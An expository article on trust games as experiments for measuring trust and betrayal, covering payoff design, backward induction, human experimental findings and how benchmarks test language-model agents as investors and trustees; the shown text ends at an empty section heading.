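# Trust games as a test of cooperation and betrayal among AI agents

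## How the trust game works

A trust game is an experiment for two players. The first player, the investor (many papers say trustor or sender), decides whether to send money to the second, the trustee. Any money sent grows before it arrives, and the trustee then decides how much to give back. Economists use the game to measure trust between strangers. The standard version comes from *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, 1995). *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) covers 162 replications of it with more than 23,000 participants.

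Researchers now have AI agents play this game. These agents are programs that act on a user's behalf, usually with a language model choosing the actions. An agent makes an investor's move when it pays a supplier's agent before the goods arrive, or when it hands another agent part of a job and part of its budget. If the partner then takes the money and does nothing, the first agent's user bears the loss. The trust game represents that risk with two decisions, so it is easy to run many times and easy to score, and researchers can compare the scores with three decades of human results.

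### The game as a tree

In the simplest version, each player makes one choice between two actions. EconPort's *Trust Game*, a page in an online handbook of experimental economics, describes a version in which both players start with $5. The investor can keep the $5, which ends the game, or pass all of it to the trustee. The experimenter triples whatever the investor passes, so the trustee receives $15 and can either return $7.50 or keep everything. Game theorists draw such a game in extensive form, as a tree that shows the order of moves, what each player knows when they move, and the payoffs at the end of each path.

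```
Investor
 ├─ keeps ...................... investor $5.00   trustee $5.00
 └─ trusts ($5 becomes $15)
     └─ Trustee
         ├─ shares ............. investor $7.50   trustee $12.50
         └─ keeps everything ... investor $0.00   trustee $20.00
```

The dollar amounts can change without changing the kind of game, as long as the players rank the outcomes in the same order. *Trust Games and Beyond* (Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi, 2019) gives that order. The investor does best when the trustee shares, second best by not trusting, and worst when the trustee keeps everything. The trustee does best by keeping everything, second best by sharing, and worst when the investor doesn't trust.

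They also use the sociologist James Coleman's conditions for a situation to involve trust. The investor must trust voluntarily, and the trustee must choose later, with the chance to honour or abuse trust only if the investor has extended it. If the trustee abuses that trust, the investor must end up worse off than if they had kept the money. Betrayal, in this sense, is a trustee's choice that causes such a loss.

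### Why selfish players never get started

A strategy is a complete plan for playing the game, including what to do at points that play may never reach. In the tree above, the trustee's possible strategies are "share if trusted" and "keep everything if trusted". The trustee has one of these strategies even if the investor keeps the $5.

Game theorists predict what purely selfish players will do by working from the last decision back to the first, a method called backward induction. The trustee decides last and would get $12.50 by sharing or $20 by keeping everything, so the trustee keeps everything. The investor can foresee this and keeps the $5, because trusting would bring $0. Both players end up with $5, although the investor would have received $7.50 and the trustee $12.50 if the investor had trusted and the trustee had shared.

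An action is dominated if some other action never pays less, whatever the other player does, and sometimes pays more. Sharing is dominated for a selfish trustee because it costs $7.50 if the investor trusts and makes no difference if the investor keeps the money. Trusting is not dominated for the investor, because it pays more than keeping the money if the trustee shares and less if the trustee does not. The investor therefore has to consider what the trustee is likely to do, while a selfish trustee can decide without predicting the investor's choice.

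A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In one Nash equilibrium of this game, the investor keeps the $5 and the trustee plans to keep everything if trusted. There are others. Suppose the trustee plans to toss a coin between sharing and keeping everything. The investor can then expect $3.75 from trusting, so the investor keeps the $5. Because the trustee never has to toss the coin, the trustee gains nothing by changing the plan. This is also a Nash equilibrium, even though a selfish trustee would drop the plan the moment the investor trusted. A subgame perfect equilibrium excludes such plans because it requires that no player could gain by deviating at any point in the game tree, including points that play never reaches. Backward induction shows that the only subgame perfect equilibrium here is the first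 one, in which the investor doesn't trust and the trustee would keep everything.

Simulated players that do no reasoning can reach a similar outcome. In *The evolution of trust and trustworthiness*, Kumar, Capraro and Perc (2020) simulated 500 agents that played a binary trust game and tended to copy strategies that had earned more. When the investor's choice was all or nothing and a trustworthy trustee split the proceeds equally, the strategies that included trusting vanished after about 40 rounds of copying. Roughly 15% of the agents still had a strategy of reciprocating if trusted. Like the coin toss, this doesn't reduce an agent's earnings when nobody trusts. Kumar and colleagues found that trust collapsed in the same way on nearly every network they tried. It survived only on a network with a few very well-connected agents, when the copying rule ignored how many connections each agent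 had.

### The investment game of 1995

Berg and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing choices with amounts. The investor has $10 and sends some amount x, from $0 to $10. The experimenter multiplies it by 3, a factor known as the multiplier, and the trustee returns some amount y out of the 3x that arrives. The payoffs are:

- investor: 10 − x + y
- trustee: 3x − y, plus any endowment the trustee started with (in 1995, another $10)

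As before, we can solve the game by backward induction. Every dollar the trustee returns lowers the trustee's payoff by a dollar, so a selfish trustee returns y = 0 whatever amount x the investor sends. The investor's payoff is then 10 − x, which is highest at x = 0. Both players finish with the $10 they began with.

Yet each dollar sent adds two dollars to the players' combined wealth. If the investor sends all $10, the trustee holds $40 in total (EconPort, 2006). If the trustee then returns $15, the investor ends with $15 and the trustee with $25. If the investor sends x, any return larger than x and smaller than 3x leaves both players better off than if the investor had sent nothing. The investor breaks even when the trustee returns a third of the tripled money. Returning less than that is betrayal in the sense given above, even if the trustee returns something.

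A trustee's strategy is longer in this game than in the binary one because it must include a return for every amount the investor might send. Some experimenters use the strategy method, in which trustees state all of these returns before learning which amount applies. In *The determinants of trust*, Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues (2024) used this method to collect each trustee's returns for all eleven whole amounts from 0 to 10.

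Versions of the game also differ in how much the trustee may give back, which affects what a given return percentage means. Kovacs and colleagues let trustees return money from their own endowment of 10 as well as from the tripled investment. They report the amount returned (y) as a share of that combined pot, y/(3x + 10), where x is the investment. If an investor sends 6, a 34% return on this basis is 9.5, a profit of 3.5. A return of 34% of the tripled investment alone would be 6.1, a profit of only 0.1.

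### One round or many

All of this assumes that the players meet once. In a repeated game, the same players play over several rounds and can react to earlier ones. *Trust learning in the repeated trust game* (Duncan, Sganzerla and colleagues, 2025) gathers 68 studies of this kind, in which investors can learn about a partner over several encounters.

Repeating the game does not help selfish players if they know which round is the last. The trustee will keep everything in that round, so the investor will not trust them. Good behaviour in the round before therefore earns the trustee nothing, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Experimenters can avoid a known ending by letting chance decide after each round whether another follows. The probability that it does is called the continuation probability, δ. With δ = 0.75, a pair plays four rounds on average.

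Suppose the $5 game is repeated with an investor who trusts until the first betrayal and never afterwards. A trustee who always shares earns $12.50 a round, while one who keeps everything earns $20 once and $5 in every round after that. If δ is the chance of another round, sharing earns at least as much on average when 12.5/(1 − δ) ≥ 20 + 5δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5. Above that threshold, or at it, even a selfish trustee may share, so an investor who sees sharing learns little about the trustee's character. Berg and colleagues had their players meet only once to exclude this motive.

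### What people do

The experimenters also excluded other motives for sending money. Players could not make binding agreements or punish anyone, and a double-blind procedure kept every decision anonymous. EconPort's summary of the experiment, *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, reports that 30 of 32 investors still sent something. The average was $5.16, and five investors sent the full $10.

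Trustees varied much more. Of the 28 whose investors had sent more than $1, twelve returned $0 or $1. EconPort counts another twelve who returned more than the investor had sent, while *Reciprocal Motives*, a later paper on the same kind of behaviour, counts eleven. Investors lost an average of 50 cents. (The summary prints the average return as $4.56, but a 50-cent loss on the average $5.16 sent implies $4.66.) Investors who sent $5 got back $7.17 on average, and those who sent $10 got back $10.20. These figures imply that the nineteen investors who sent other amounts sent $85 in total and got back about $55. Ashraf et al. (2006) note in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* that investors also lost money on average in many later experiments.

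Berg and colleagues then ran the game with 28 new pairs who first read a summary of what the earlier players had done. Investors sent only slightly more, $5.36 on average, but got back $6.46, a profit of $1.10. The evidence that trustees returned more is weak (p = 0.1), though the amounts they returned followed the amounts sent more closely than before.

Ortmann, Fitzgerald and Boeing (2000) tested whether investors send money because they have not thought the game through. They changed how they presented the information and used a questionnaire that prompted players to reason strategically. To their surprise, none of these treatments reduced the amount invested.

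Larger samples give similar results. Kovacs and colleagues ran the game with 7,236 people in samples representative of the populations of Germany, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, the UK and the US. Investors sent 60% of their endowment on average, and trustees returned 34% of the pot available. The same paper cites averages of 50% and 37% from a meta-analysis of 84 experiments. These are useful benchmarks for an AI agent, but they are averages over different protocols, and the protocol affects how people play. Johnson and Mislin found that the amount sent depends significantly on whether the investor faces a simulated partner, and that the share returned depends on the multiplier.

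In binary trust games, the rate at which trustees share can vary widely even when investors trust at similar rates. EconPort describes an experiment by Cox and Deck in which 17 of 30 investors trusted and only 4 of those 17 trustees shared. *Trust versus Rationality*, by Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer, reviews two studies in which an investor could turn $5 into $20 for the trustee, who could send back $10 or nothing. In these studies, 64% and 56% of investors trusted, and 79% and 90% of trustees shared. Anonymity probably accounts for part of the difference in sharing. Cox and Deck attribute the difference between their results and other trust-game data to how well the procedure hid players' decisions. Dunning and colleagues report that making the investor's decision completely private left trust unchanged but lowered the rate at which trustees honoured it.

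### What the two moves measure

Researchers usually read the amount sent as trust and the amount returned as trustworthiness, or as reciprocity, which means returning more because the other player chose to trust. But either amount may also reflect generosity. In the investment game, the experimenter triples whatever the investor sends, so an investor who likes to see others do well has a reason to send some money even if they expect nothing back.

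The standard check is a dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide money and the other has no say. Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi describe an experiment by James Cox that ran such controls for both roles. Investors sent $5.97 on average in the ordinary game, and $3.63 when the recipient could not send anything back. Trustees returned $4.94 in the ordinary game, and $2.06 when they held comparable sums that no investor had chosen to send them. On these numbers, about three fifths of what investors sent and two fifths of what trustees returned would have been given without trust or reciprocity. The share for investors was smaller in a second experiment that Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi report, by Chaudhuri and Gangadharan. Investors there sent $4.33 in the trust game and about $1.35 in the dictator game, and the gap was larger for those who expected more back. Kovacs and colleagues, with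 a much bigger sample, found that giving in a dictator game predicted the amount sent better than anything else they measured, including the return people expected, but it accounted for only 13% of the variation.

Beliefs and attitudes to risk do not explain the rest very well either. In the first of the two studies that Dunning and colleagues review, investors put the chance that the trustee would share at 45% on average, but said they would want a 62% chance of winning to stake the same $5 on a lottery. Based on their own answers, only 30% should have trusted, less than half the number who did. Dunning and colleagues think many people trust because they feel they ought to, and because refusing would insult the other person.

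Other evidence suggests that investors are more cautious with people than with lotteries. In an experiment described by Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi, Bohnet and Zeckhauser asked investors for the lowest chance of a good outcome they would accept. Investors demanded a higher chance when the outcome depended on another person's decision than when it depended on a lottery. Bohnet and Zeckhauser called this betrayal aversion, though *Heuristic Trust* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2025) cites later work that casts doubt on it.

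Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi recommend that researchers using the game as a measure have the same players play both the trust game and a dictator control, and score the difference between the two. The order of the games then needs to vary, because people's choices can depend on which one they play first.

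## Setting the payoffs and the order of moves

The designer of a trust game chooses the payoffs, which determine how much trust the investor needs before investing. Even when two games have the same tree, an investor may refuse in one despite thinking the trustee is probably honest, but refuse in the other only if it thinks the trustee will almost certainly cheat. The designer also decides whether the trustee sees the investor's move before choosing its own, which affects how the trustee's choice should be interpreted.

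### Which payoffs make a trust game

A binary trust game has three outcomes and two players, so the designer has six numbers to set. Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi label them as follows:

| Outcome | Investor | Trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Investor doesn't trust | S | T |
| Investor trusts, trustee shares | G | H |
| Investor trusts, trustee keeps everything | B | C |

The game is a trust game if the investor's payoffs satisfy G > S > B and the trustee's satisfy C > H > T. The $5 game meets both conditions, since 7.50 > 5 > 0 and 20 > 12.50 > 5.

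If B were as high as S, the investor would risk nothing, so investing would not be a sign of trust. If G were no higher than S, a selfish investor would have no reason to trust even a trustee who was certain to share. If H were below T, a trustee who shared would end up worse off than if the investor had refused, so cooperation would not benefit both players.

Some researchers deliberately reverse C > H. *A Computational Model of Non-optimal Suspiciousness in the Minnesota Trust Game* describes a design with two conditions. In one, the trustee earns more by hurting the investor than by choosing the fair split, as usual, and in the other the trustee earns less. An investor who refuses in the second condition can't be worried about greed, because a greedy trustee would choose the fair split. The investor must suspect that the trustee would give up money to hurt them. Comparing the two conditions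 is a useful control for AI agents, because an agent that refuses equally often in both isn't responding to the trustee's incentives and may have misread the payoffs.

To these inequalities, Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi add the condition that trust should raise the players' combined payoff. Games differ in whether the size of this gain depends on the trustee. In the investment game, the total rises by the same amount even if the trustee keeps everything. In an earlier game by the economist David Kreps, both players get $0 without trust and $10 each if the trustee honours it, for a total of $20. If the trustee abuses it, the investor loses $5 and the trustee gets $15, for a total of $10. An investor who only wants to increase the total has less reason to trust when betrayal would destroy more of the gain.

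### One tempted player or two

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and both are tempted to defect. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that tests language models in several such games. In its version of the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player earns one point more by defecting, whatever the other does.

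In a trust game, only the trustee can gain by betraying a cooperative partner. An investor who is sure the trustee will share does best by trusting, so a selfish investor refuses only out of doubt about the trustee. In a prisoner's dilemma, a selfish player would defect even against a partner who was certain to cooperate, so we can't infer from a defection what the player expected. The trust game also separates trust from trustworthiness by assigning them to different players.

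Some benchmarks use the name "trust game" for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Interactive Benchmarks* (Yue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has six language models play a "Trust Game" in which both players choose at the same time in every round, and chance decides whether another round follows. Two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 0, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator loses 1. The paper identifies this as an iterated prisoner's dilemma and scores each model by its average payoff per round against all the others. That is a reasonable test of whether a model can sustain profitable cooperation, but the game has no investor or trustee, so the score can't show which models would trust or which would repay trust. A benchmark isn't a trust game if the supposed investor would gain by defecting against a partner who was certain to cooperate.

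### The break-even belief

Suppose the investor thinks the trustee will share with probability p. Trusting then brings pG + (1 − p)B on average, and refusing brings S. The two are equal when

p = (S − B) / (G − B)

This fraction is the break-even belief. Its numerator is what the investor loses if the trustee keeps everything, and its denominator is that loss plus the investor's gain if the trustee shares. A risk-neutral investor who cares only about their own payoff trusts if their belief that the trustee will share is higher than this and refuses if it is lower.

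The payoffs determine how likely the trustee must be to share for the investor to break even on average by trusting. In the game that Bohnet and Zeckhauser used to study betrayal aversion, both players get 10 if the investor doesn't trust, and 15 if the investor trusts and the trustee shares. If the trustee keeps the larger share, the investor gets 8 and the trustee gets 22. By trusting, the investor could lose 2 or gain 5, so the break-even probability of sharing is 2/7, or about 29%. *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) later used the same payoffs with language-model agents.

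*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) uses a loan to study what happens when the investor can pay to inspect the trustee. Alice can lend $100,000 to Bob, whose robot acts for him. If she declines, neither gains anything. If she lends and the robot cooperates, they split a $40,000 profit, gaining $20,000 each. If it defects, Bob takes her $100,000. Alice therefore breaks even when the probability that the robot cooperates is 100/120, or about 83%.

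In CoopEval's trust game, the investor has already entrusted $1 to the trustee and must decide whether to entrust another $4. The trustee's business multiplies everything it has received by 4, and the trustee either splits the proceeds equally with the investor or keeps them all. In each cell below, the investor's payoff comes first.

| | Trustee shares | Trustee keeps everything |
|---|---|---|
| Investor entrusts the other $4 | 10, 10 | 0, 20 |
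| Investor keeps the $4 | 6, 2 | 4, 4 |

If the investor entrusts the $4, the trustee has $5, which grows to $20. If the investor keeps the $4, only the trustee's first dollar grows, to $4, and the investor gets another $2 if the trustee shares. Refusing therefore has no single payoff S, so we have to compare the investor's two choices separately for each choice the trustee could make. Entrusting the $4 leaves the investor with $10 instead of $6 if the trustee shares, and with nothing instead of $4 if the trustee doesn't. Since the possible gain and loss are both $4, the investor breaks even when the probability that the trustee shares is 1/2.

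| Game | Investor's possible loss | Investor's possible gain | Break-even belief | Trustee's payoff from sharing, from keeping | Combined payoff: no trust, shared, betrayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bohnet and Zeckhauser | 2 | 5 | 2/7 (29%) | 15, 22 | 20, 30, 30 |
| CoopEval | 4 | 4 | 1/2 (50%) | 10, 20 | 8, 20, 20 |
| Loan (in thousands) | 100 | 20 | 5/6 (83%) | 20, 100 | 0, 40, 0 |

In the first study that Dunning and colleagues reviewed, the average estimate of the chance of sharing was 45%. A selfish, risk-neutral investor with that estimate would trust in Bohnet and Zeckhauser's game, where the break-even chance is 2/7, and refuse in the other two. Even with an estimate of 80%, the investor would refuse the loan. Refusing in Bohnet and Zeckhauser's game is therefore a sign of strong distrust, while an investor who refuses the loan may still think the trustee will probably cooperate.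 Making the loan shows great confidence in the trustee, but trusting in Bohnet and Zeckhauser's game shows little.

This limits what we can conclude from a single game. Nearly all the recent language models that Tewolde and colleagues tested did not invest when they played without any added rules. If those models were maximising their own payoff, as instructed, they estimated the probability of sharing to be below 1/2. The result doesn't show whether they would have invested if the threshold had been 2/7.

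### Choosing the threshold

If the trustee can return only a fixed share s of the multiplied investment or nothing, each dollar sent brings back sK dollars when the trustee shares, where K is the multiplier. The investor therefore expects to break even if they believe the probability of sharing is 1/(sK), whatever the amount sent. With an equal split, this break-even belief is 2/3 for a multiplier of 3, 1/2 for a multiplier of 4 (as in CoopEval) and 1/3 for a multiplier of 6.

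A designer could bracket an agent's belief about how likely the trustee is to reciprocate by varying the payoffs and noting where the agent starts to trust. It's cleaner to change only the investor's payoff after betrayal than to change the multiplier, because a larger multiplier also gives the trustee more to keep, and Johnson and Mislin found that the share people return depends on the multiplier. If we lower the 8 in Bohnet and Zeckhauser's game to 0, the break-even belief rises from 2/7 to 2/3, while the trustee still chooses between 15 and 22. The Minnesota Trust Game uses this method in its ordinary condition, where the investor's bad outcome gets worse from one decision to the next until the investor stops trusting.

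The trustee's payoffs don't appear in the break-even formula, but an investor should expect less sharing when the trustee has more to gain from betrayal. Keeping everything raises the trustee's payoff from 15 to 22 in Bohnet and Zeckhauser's game, and from 20 to 100 in the loan. *Outcomes and expectations in dilemmas of trust* (Evans and Krueger, 2014) reports two experiments in which investors concentrated on their own possible outcomes and gave the trustee's temptation too little weight. Many decided without looking up the payoffs that determined it. To test an AI agent for the same habit, a designer can hold the investor's payoffs constant and vary only the trustee's.

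Payoffs alone can't separate an investor's belief about the trustee from their dislike of risk or betrayal. An investor who thinks the trustee has a 40% chance of sharing may still refuse when the break-even chance is 2/7, because they hate being cheated. Bohnet and Zeckhauser avoided this problem by asking each investor for the minimum probability of sharing they would accept, after the trustees' decisions had already been collected. If the proportion of trustees who shared was at least as high as the investor's minimum, the investor's money went to a randomly chosen trustee. Otherwise the investor kept the safe payoff. The investor's answer couldn't change the proportion, so they had nothing to gain by misstating their minimum.

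A selfish, risk-neutral investor would answer 2/7. An investor who gives a higher answer is somewhat reluctant to trust, and the lottery version measures how much of that reluctance is about risk in general. Xie and colleagues use both versions with language models.

### What the trustee sees

In CoopEval's game, the trustee cannot see whether the investor entrusted the $4, so the players in effect choose at the same time. This doesn't change the prediction for selfish players. Backward induction requires an order of moves, but we can reach the same result by deleting dominated actions one after another (iterated elimination).

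At first, neither of the investor's actions is dominated, since entrusting the $4 is better if the trustee shares and worse if not. The trustee gets more by keeping everything whether the investor entrusts the $4 (20 instead of 10) or not (4 instead of 2), so we can delete sharing. If the trustee keeps everything, the investor gets 0 by entrusting the $4 and 4 by keeping it, so we delete entrusting as well. Both players end up with 4. The investor needs one more step of reasoning than in a prisoner's dilemma, because they must work out what the trustee will do before they can rule out entrusting the $4.

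Because the trustee in CoopEval's game already holds a dollar, the only Nash equilibrium is for the investor to refuse and the trustee to keep everything. In the $5 game, planning to toss a coin cost the trustee nothing if the investor refused. In CoopEval's game, the same plan costs the trustee $1 on average even after a refusal, because the trustee might have to split the proceeds of that first dollar. The design also gives researchers a decision from every trustee, but they should score it carefully, because a trustee who keeps everything has betrayed the investor's decision to trust only if the investor entrusted the $4.

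When players aren't purely selfish, it matters a great deal whether the trustee can see the investor's move. A trustee who would gladly repay $4 after seeing the investor trust them may keep everything if they can't see the move and expect the investor to refuse.

*Sequential vs. Simultaneous Trust* (Gross, Servátka and Vadovič, 2019) compared sequential and simultaneous trust games with 156 students in New Zealand. Investors could send any whole amount from $0 to $10, the experimenter tripled it, and trustees returned either half of the tripled amount or nothing. Investors would break even on average if the probability of getting half back was 2/3. In 41 pairs the trustee saw the amount sent before deciding, and in the other 37 the trustee decided without seeing it.

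| | Trustee sees the amount | Trustee doesn't see it |
|---|---|---|
| Average amount sent | $6.59 | $5.22 |
| Investors who sent all $10 | 51% | 24% |
| Trustees who returned half | 20 of 41 | 10 of 37 |
| Investors' average estimate of sharing | 51% | 46% |
| Investors' average final payoff | $10.44 | $6.89 |

The difference in the average amount sent is only weakly significant (p = 0.092), but the difference in investors' payoffs is clear (p = 0.002). Among trustees who could see the amount sent, 19 of the 21 who received the full investment returned half, compared with one of the 20 who received less or nothing. In the simultaneous version, investors could not prompt this response by being generous.

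But making investments visible doesn't always increase them. Gross and colleagues give a theoretical counterexample in which the chance that the trustee shares rises from 66% for an investment of $0 to 76% for an investment of $10. A risk-neutral investor sends all $10 whether or not the trustee can see the amount. A risk-averse investor sends nothing if the amount is visible, because a small investment doesn't raise the chance of sharing enough. If the amount is hidden, the trustee responds to the average investment they expect. The risk-neutral investor raises that average, so the risk-averse investor has a better chance of a return and sends about $3.40. In their model, hiding the amount can't increase investment if all investors are alike. Tests in which copies of one model play every investor come close to that case, although copies can still choose differently.

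Designers can use the strategy method to collect both players' decisions at once while preserving reciprocity, because the trustee's answer still depends on the investor's move. Gross and colleagues note that this method often gives similar results to letting trustees respond to a real move, though some experiments have found the opposite.

### Does the order matter if nobody can see?

Some economists have suggested that the order of moves can matter even when moves are hidden, because people who know that another player has already moved behave almost as if they had seen the move. This idea is known as virtual observability. Capra, Holt and Lin (2025), in *Virtual Observability in Sequential Play*, tested a version of it with 108 participants at the Claremont Colleges in California. Both players started with $4. The investor chose how much to send, the experimenter tripled it, and the trustee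 chose to return $0, $2, $4, $6 or $8. The transfer went through only if the trustee returned at least twice what the investor had sent. Otherwise both players ended with $2.

Neither player saw the other's choice. In one version the investor chose first, and in the other the trustee did. Each participant played both versions once, without feedback in between. If first movers behaved as though the second mover could see their choice, investors who went first would send all $4 and trustees who went first would return nothing.

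The order made no detectable difference. Investors sent $1.94 on average when they moved first and $1.98 when they moved second (p = 0.795). Trustees returned $5.52 when the investor moved first and $5.37 when the trustee did (p = 0.660). Sixty participants had the same role in both versions, and their choices didn't shift systematically either. The same participants did respond to order in another game, the traveler's dilemma, in which two players each claim between $4 and $8 and the lower claim earns a bonus. In that game, 37% of first movers made the lowest claim, compared with 15% of second movers. Capra and colleagues suggest that concerns about fairness may outweigh the effect of timing in the trust game.

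Their payoffs are unusual, though, because they tempt the investor instead of the trustee. An investor who sends nothing keeps the $4 and also collects whatever the trustee returns, so sending nothing always earns the investor the most. The trustee does best by returning exactly twice what the investor sent, since returning less cancels the transfer. The experiment therefore can't show whether the order of moves affects a trustee who is tempted to betray. Its results also don't conflict with those of Gross and colleagues, who changed both the order of moves and what the trustee could see.

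For tests of AI agents, the more important choice is what to put in the trustee's prompt. The software usually has to query one model before the other, even when the game is meant to be simultaneous. The prompt should tell the trustee whether the investor has already decided, but should include the investor's decision only if the game is meant to be sequential.

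## Giving one player finer choices than the other

In the $5 game, both players choose between two actions, and in the investment game both choose an amount. A designer can also mix the two. Gross and colleagues let investors send any whole-dollar amount from $0 to $10 but let trustees return only half or nothing. "Unequal granularity" describes a design in which one player can divide a choice more finely than the other, and isn't the name of an established game. *The Problem with All-or-nothing Trust Games* (Schniter, Sheremeta and Shields, 2015) uses the closest wording, "granularity of the investor's action space".

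An agent can look trusting in one version of a trust game and distrustful in another because the versions offer different options, without any change in its beliefs or preferences. Results for AI agents may therefore not be comparable across benchmarks that offer different options. Gómez-Miñambres, Schniter and Shields (2019) note in *Investment Choice Architecture in Trust Games* that many behavioural economists nevertheless treat games with two or three options as equivalent to games with a continuous choice.

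### Four designs

Suppose the investor has an endowment E and chooses an investment x from a set A_I of amounts between 0 and E. The trustee receives Kx, where K is the multiplier, and chooses a return y from a set A_T(x) of amounts between 0 and Kx. The trustee's set depends on x because nobody can return more than arrived. With E = 10 and K = 3, typical sets are:

- coarse investor: A_I = {0, 10}
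- fine investor: A_I = {0, 1, 2, …, 10}
- coarse trustee: A_T(x) = {0, 1.5x}
- fine trustee: A_T(x) = {0, 1, 2, …, 3x}

Granularity is unequal when one player has a coarse set and the other a fine one. Combining the sets gives four designs.

| Design | Investor's options | Trustee's options after an investment of 10 | Trustee's possible strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both coarse | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Coarse investor, fine trustee | 2 | 31 | 31 |
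| Fine investor, coarse trustee | 11 | 2 | 1,024 |
| Both fine | 11 | 31 | about 528 billion |

The last column is so uneven because a trustee's strategy must include a return for every possible investment. A half-or-nothing trustee facing a fine investor makes ten separate yes-or-no decisions, which gives 2¹⁰ strategies. This variety is useful because the trustee can treat large and small investments differently, as trustees did in the experiment by Gross and colleagues. A test with an all-or-nothing investor can't detect that pattern.

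Examples of all four designs exist. Bohnet and Zeckhauser's game is coarse for both players, as is a three-player version in *Coopshift* (2026), a study of cooperation among language models. In that version, an investor with 10 points faces two trustees, and each trustee either returns a fixed sum, which the designers set between 6 and 9, or keeps everything. The prompts in *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (2026) give both players fine choices. The investor can invest any part of $100, and the trustee can return anything from nothing to the whole tripled amount. Xie and colleagues use both a fine game and Bohnet and Zeckhauser's coarse one, so even results from a single paper may need to be separated by design.

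The smallest trust game that gives the trustee finer choices than the investor is probably the "minimal trust game" in *Isomorphic Strategy Spaces in Game Theory* (2013). The investor has one unit and either keeps it or invests it. If the investor invests, the trustee receives three units and can return 0, 1, 2 or 3 of them. Returning 0 is a betrayal, and returning 1 lets the investor break even. Returning 2 leaves both players one unit better off than if the investor had kept the unit, and returning 3 gives the investor everything.

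The reverse design, in which the investor has finer choices than the trustee, suits researchers who mainly want to measure trust. *In smiles we trust?* (Reed, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which people could invest up to 50 cents in a partner who would either split the tripled money or keep it all. Average investments ranged from 17 to 36 cents, depending on how the experimenters described the partner and whether the partner smiled in a video. An all-or-nothing version would have recorded only how many people invested. Kovařík and colleagues also study a version of their loan game in which Alice can trust partially while Bob's robot can still only cooperate or defect.

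Some designs fall between coarse and fine. In *Oxytocin-Trust Link in Oxytocin-Sensitive Participants and Those Without Autistic Traits*, investors could send 0, 4, 8 or 12 units, and trustees could return any amount they held. The number of options in each role describes such a design better than the label "coarse" or "fine" does.

### Why the selfish prediction doesn't change

Backward induction works here as it did in the investment game. A selfish trustee chooses the smallest return in A_T(x), so the investor chooses the smallest investment in A_I, and both are 0 in all four designs. *Prior Independent Equilibria and Linear Multi-dimensional Bayesian Games* (2018) has an example in which the investor can send any amount from 0 to 1, and backward induction leads to no investment and no return. It then restricts the investor to 0 or 1 only to make the tree easier to draw.

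The argument holds whenever both players can choose zero. If a rule forced the trustee to return at least 40% of the tripled money, every dollar sent would bring back at least $1.20, and a selfish investor would send all $10. But when both can choose zero, the one-shot selfish equilibrium is the same in all of these designs, so any difference in behaviour between two of them must come from something that equilibrium leaves out, such as doubt about the trustee, aversion to risk, concern for the other player, or repetition.

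### The same investor in two designs

Take a trustee who returns half of the tripled money with probability p and nothing otherwise, whatever the amount. An investor who sends x ends with 10 + 0.5x if the trustee shares and 10 − x if not. The expected payoff is

10 + (1.5p − 1)x

This is a straight line in x that rises if p is above the break-even belief of 2/3 and falls if p is below it. An intermediate amount is never better than both extremes, so a risk-neutral investor sends all $10 or nothing in either design.

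Now suppose the investor dislikes risk. A common way to model this is to value a final amount w at √w, so that each extra dollar matters less than the one before. With p = 0.8, the expected values of three choices are:

- sending $0: √10 ≈ 3.16
- sending $7: 0.8√13.5 + 0.2√3 ≈ 3.29
- sending $10: 0.8√15 + 0.2√0 ≈ 3.10

An investor who can only send all or nothing values sending nothing at 3.16 and sending everything at 3.10, so they send nothing. If the same investor can send any whole dollar amount, they send $7, the best of the eleven options. A researcher who measures trust as the share of the endowment sent would record 0% in the first design and 70% in the second, even though the investor's beliefs and attitude to risk are the same in both.

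The gap can also run the other way, as the following table shows.

| Chance that the trustee shares | Risk-neutral investor, either design | Risk-averse investor, all or nothing | Risk-averse investor, whole dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 70% | $10 | $0 | $2 |
| 75% | $10 | $0 | $5 |
| 80% | $10 | $0 | $7 |
| 85% | $10 | $10 | $8 |
| 90% | $10 | $10 | $9 |

The risk-averse investor switches to all-in when p√15 exceeds √10, at about p = 82%. The coarse design hides the investor's willingness to take a smaller risk below that point and some remaining caution above it. If we assumed this investor was risk-neutral, we would also misread a refusal at 80% as a belief that p is below 2/3.

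With the fine design, a middling amount at least suggests that some assumption is wrong, because a risk-neutral investor who cares only about money has no reason to send this trustee $5 or $7. The investor may dislike risk, or may think that a larger sum would tempt the trustee more. Middling amounts are therefore informative when the prompt has told an agent to maximise its expected payoff.

The largest permitted investment matters as well as the size of the steps. *Partner-Specific Affective Precision in Social Active Inference* (Shah and Pashea, 2026) simulates agents that learn how predictable each partner is. Its payoffs follow the same rule, 10 + 0.5x or 10 − x, but the investor can send at most 5 of the 10. With p = 0.8, the risk-averse investor above would send all 5, and would look fully trusting if we scored investments as a share of the maximum. In this simulation, a larger investment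 also makes the partner friendlier later, so the amount sent reflects more than willingness to take a risk now.

None of this shows that risk aversion explains what real investors do. In an experiment by Houser, Schunk and Winter (2010), people's attitudes to risk predicted how much they invested when a computer determined the return, but not when a human trustee did. Hula, Vilares and colleagues (2017) noticed in *A Model of Risk and Mental State Shifts during Social Interaction* that some investors who played ten rounds with the same partner seemed to treat part of each round's endowment as theirs alone and to risk only the rest. Investors can do this when they choose from a fine scale of amounts, but in an all-or-nothing game they must either risk the whole endowment or invest nothing.

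### The same trustee in repeated play

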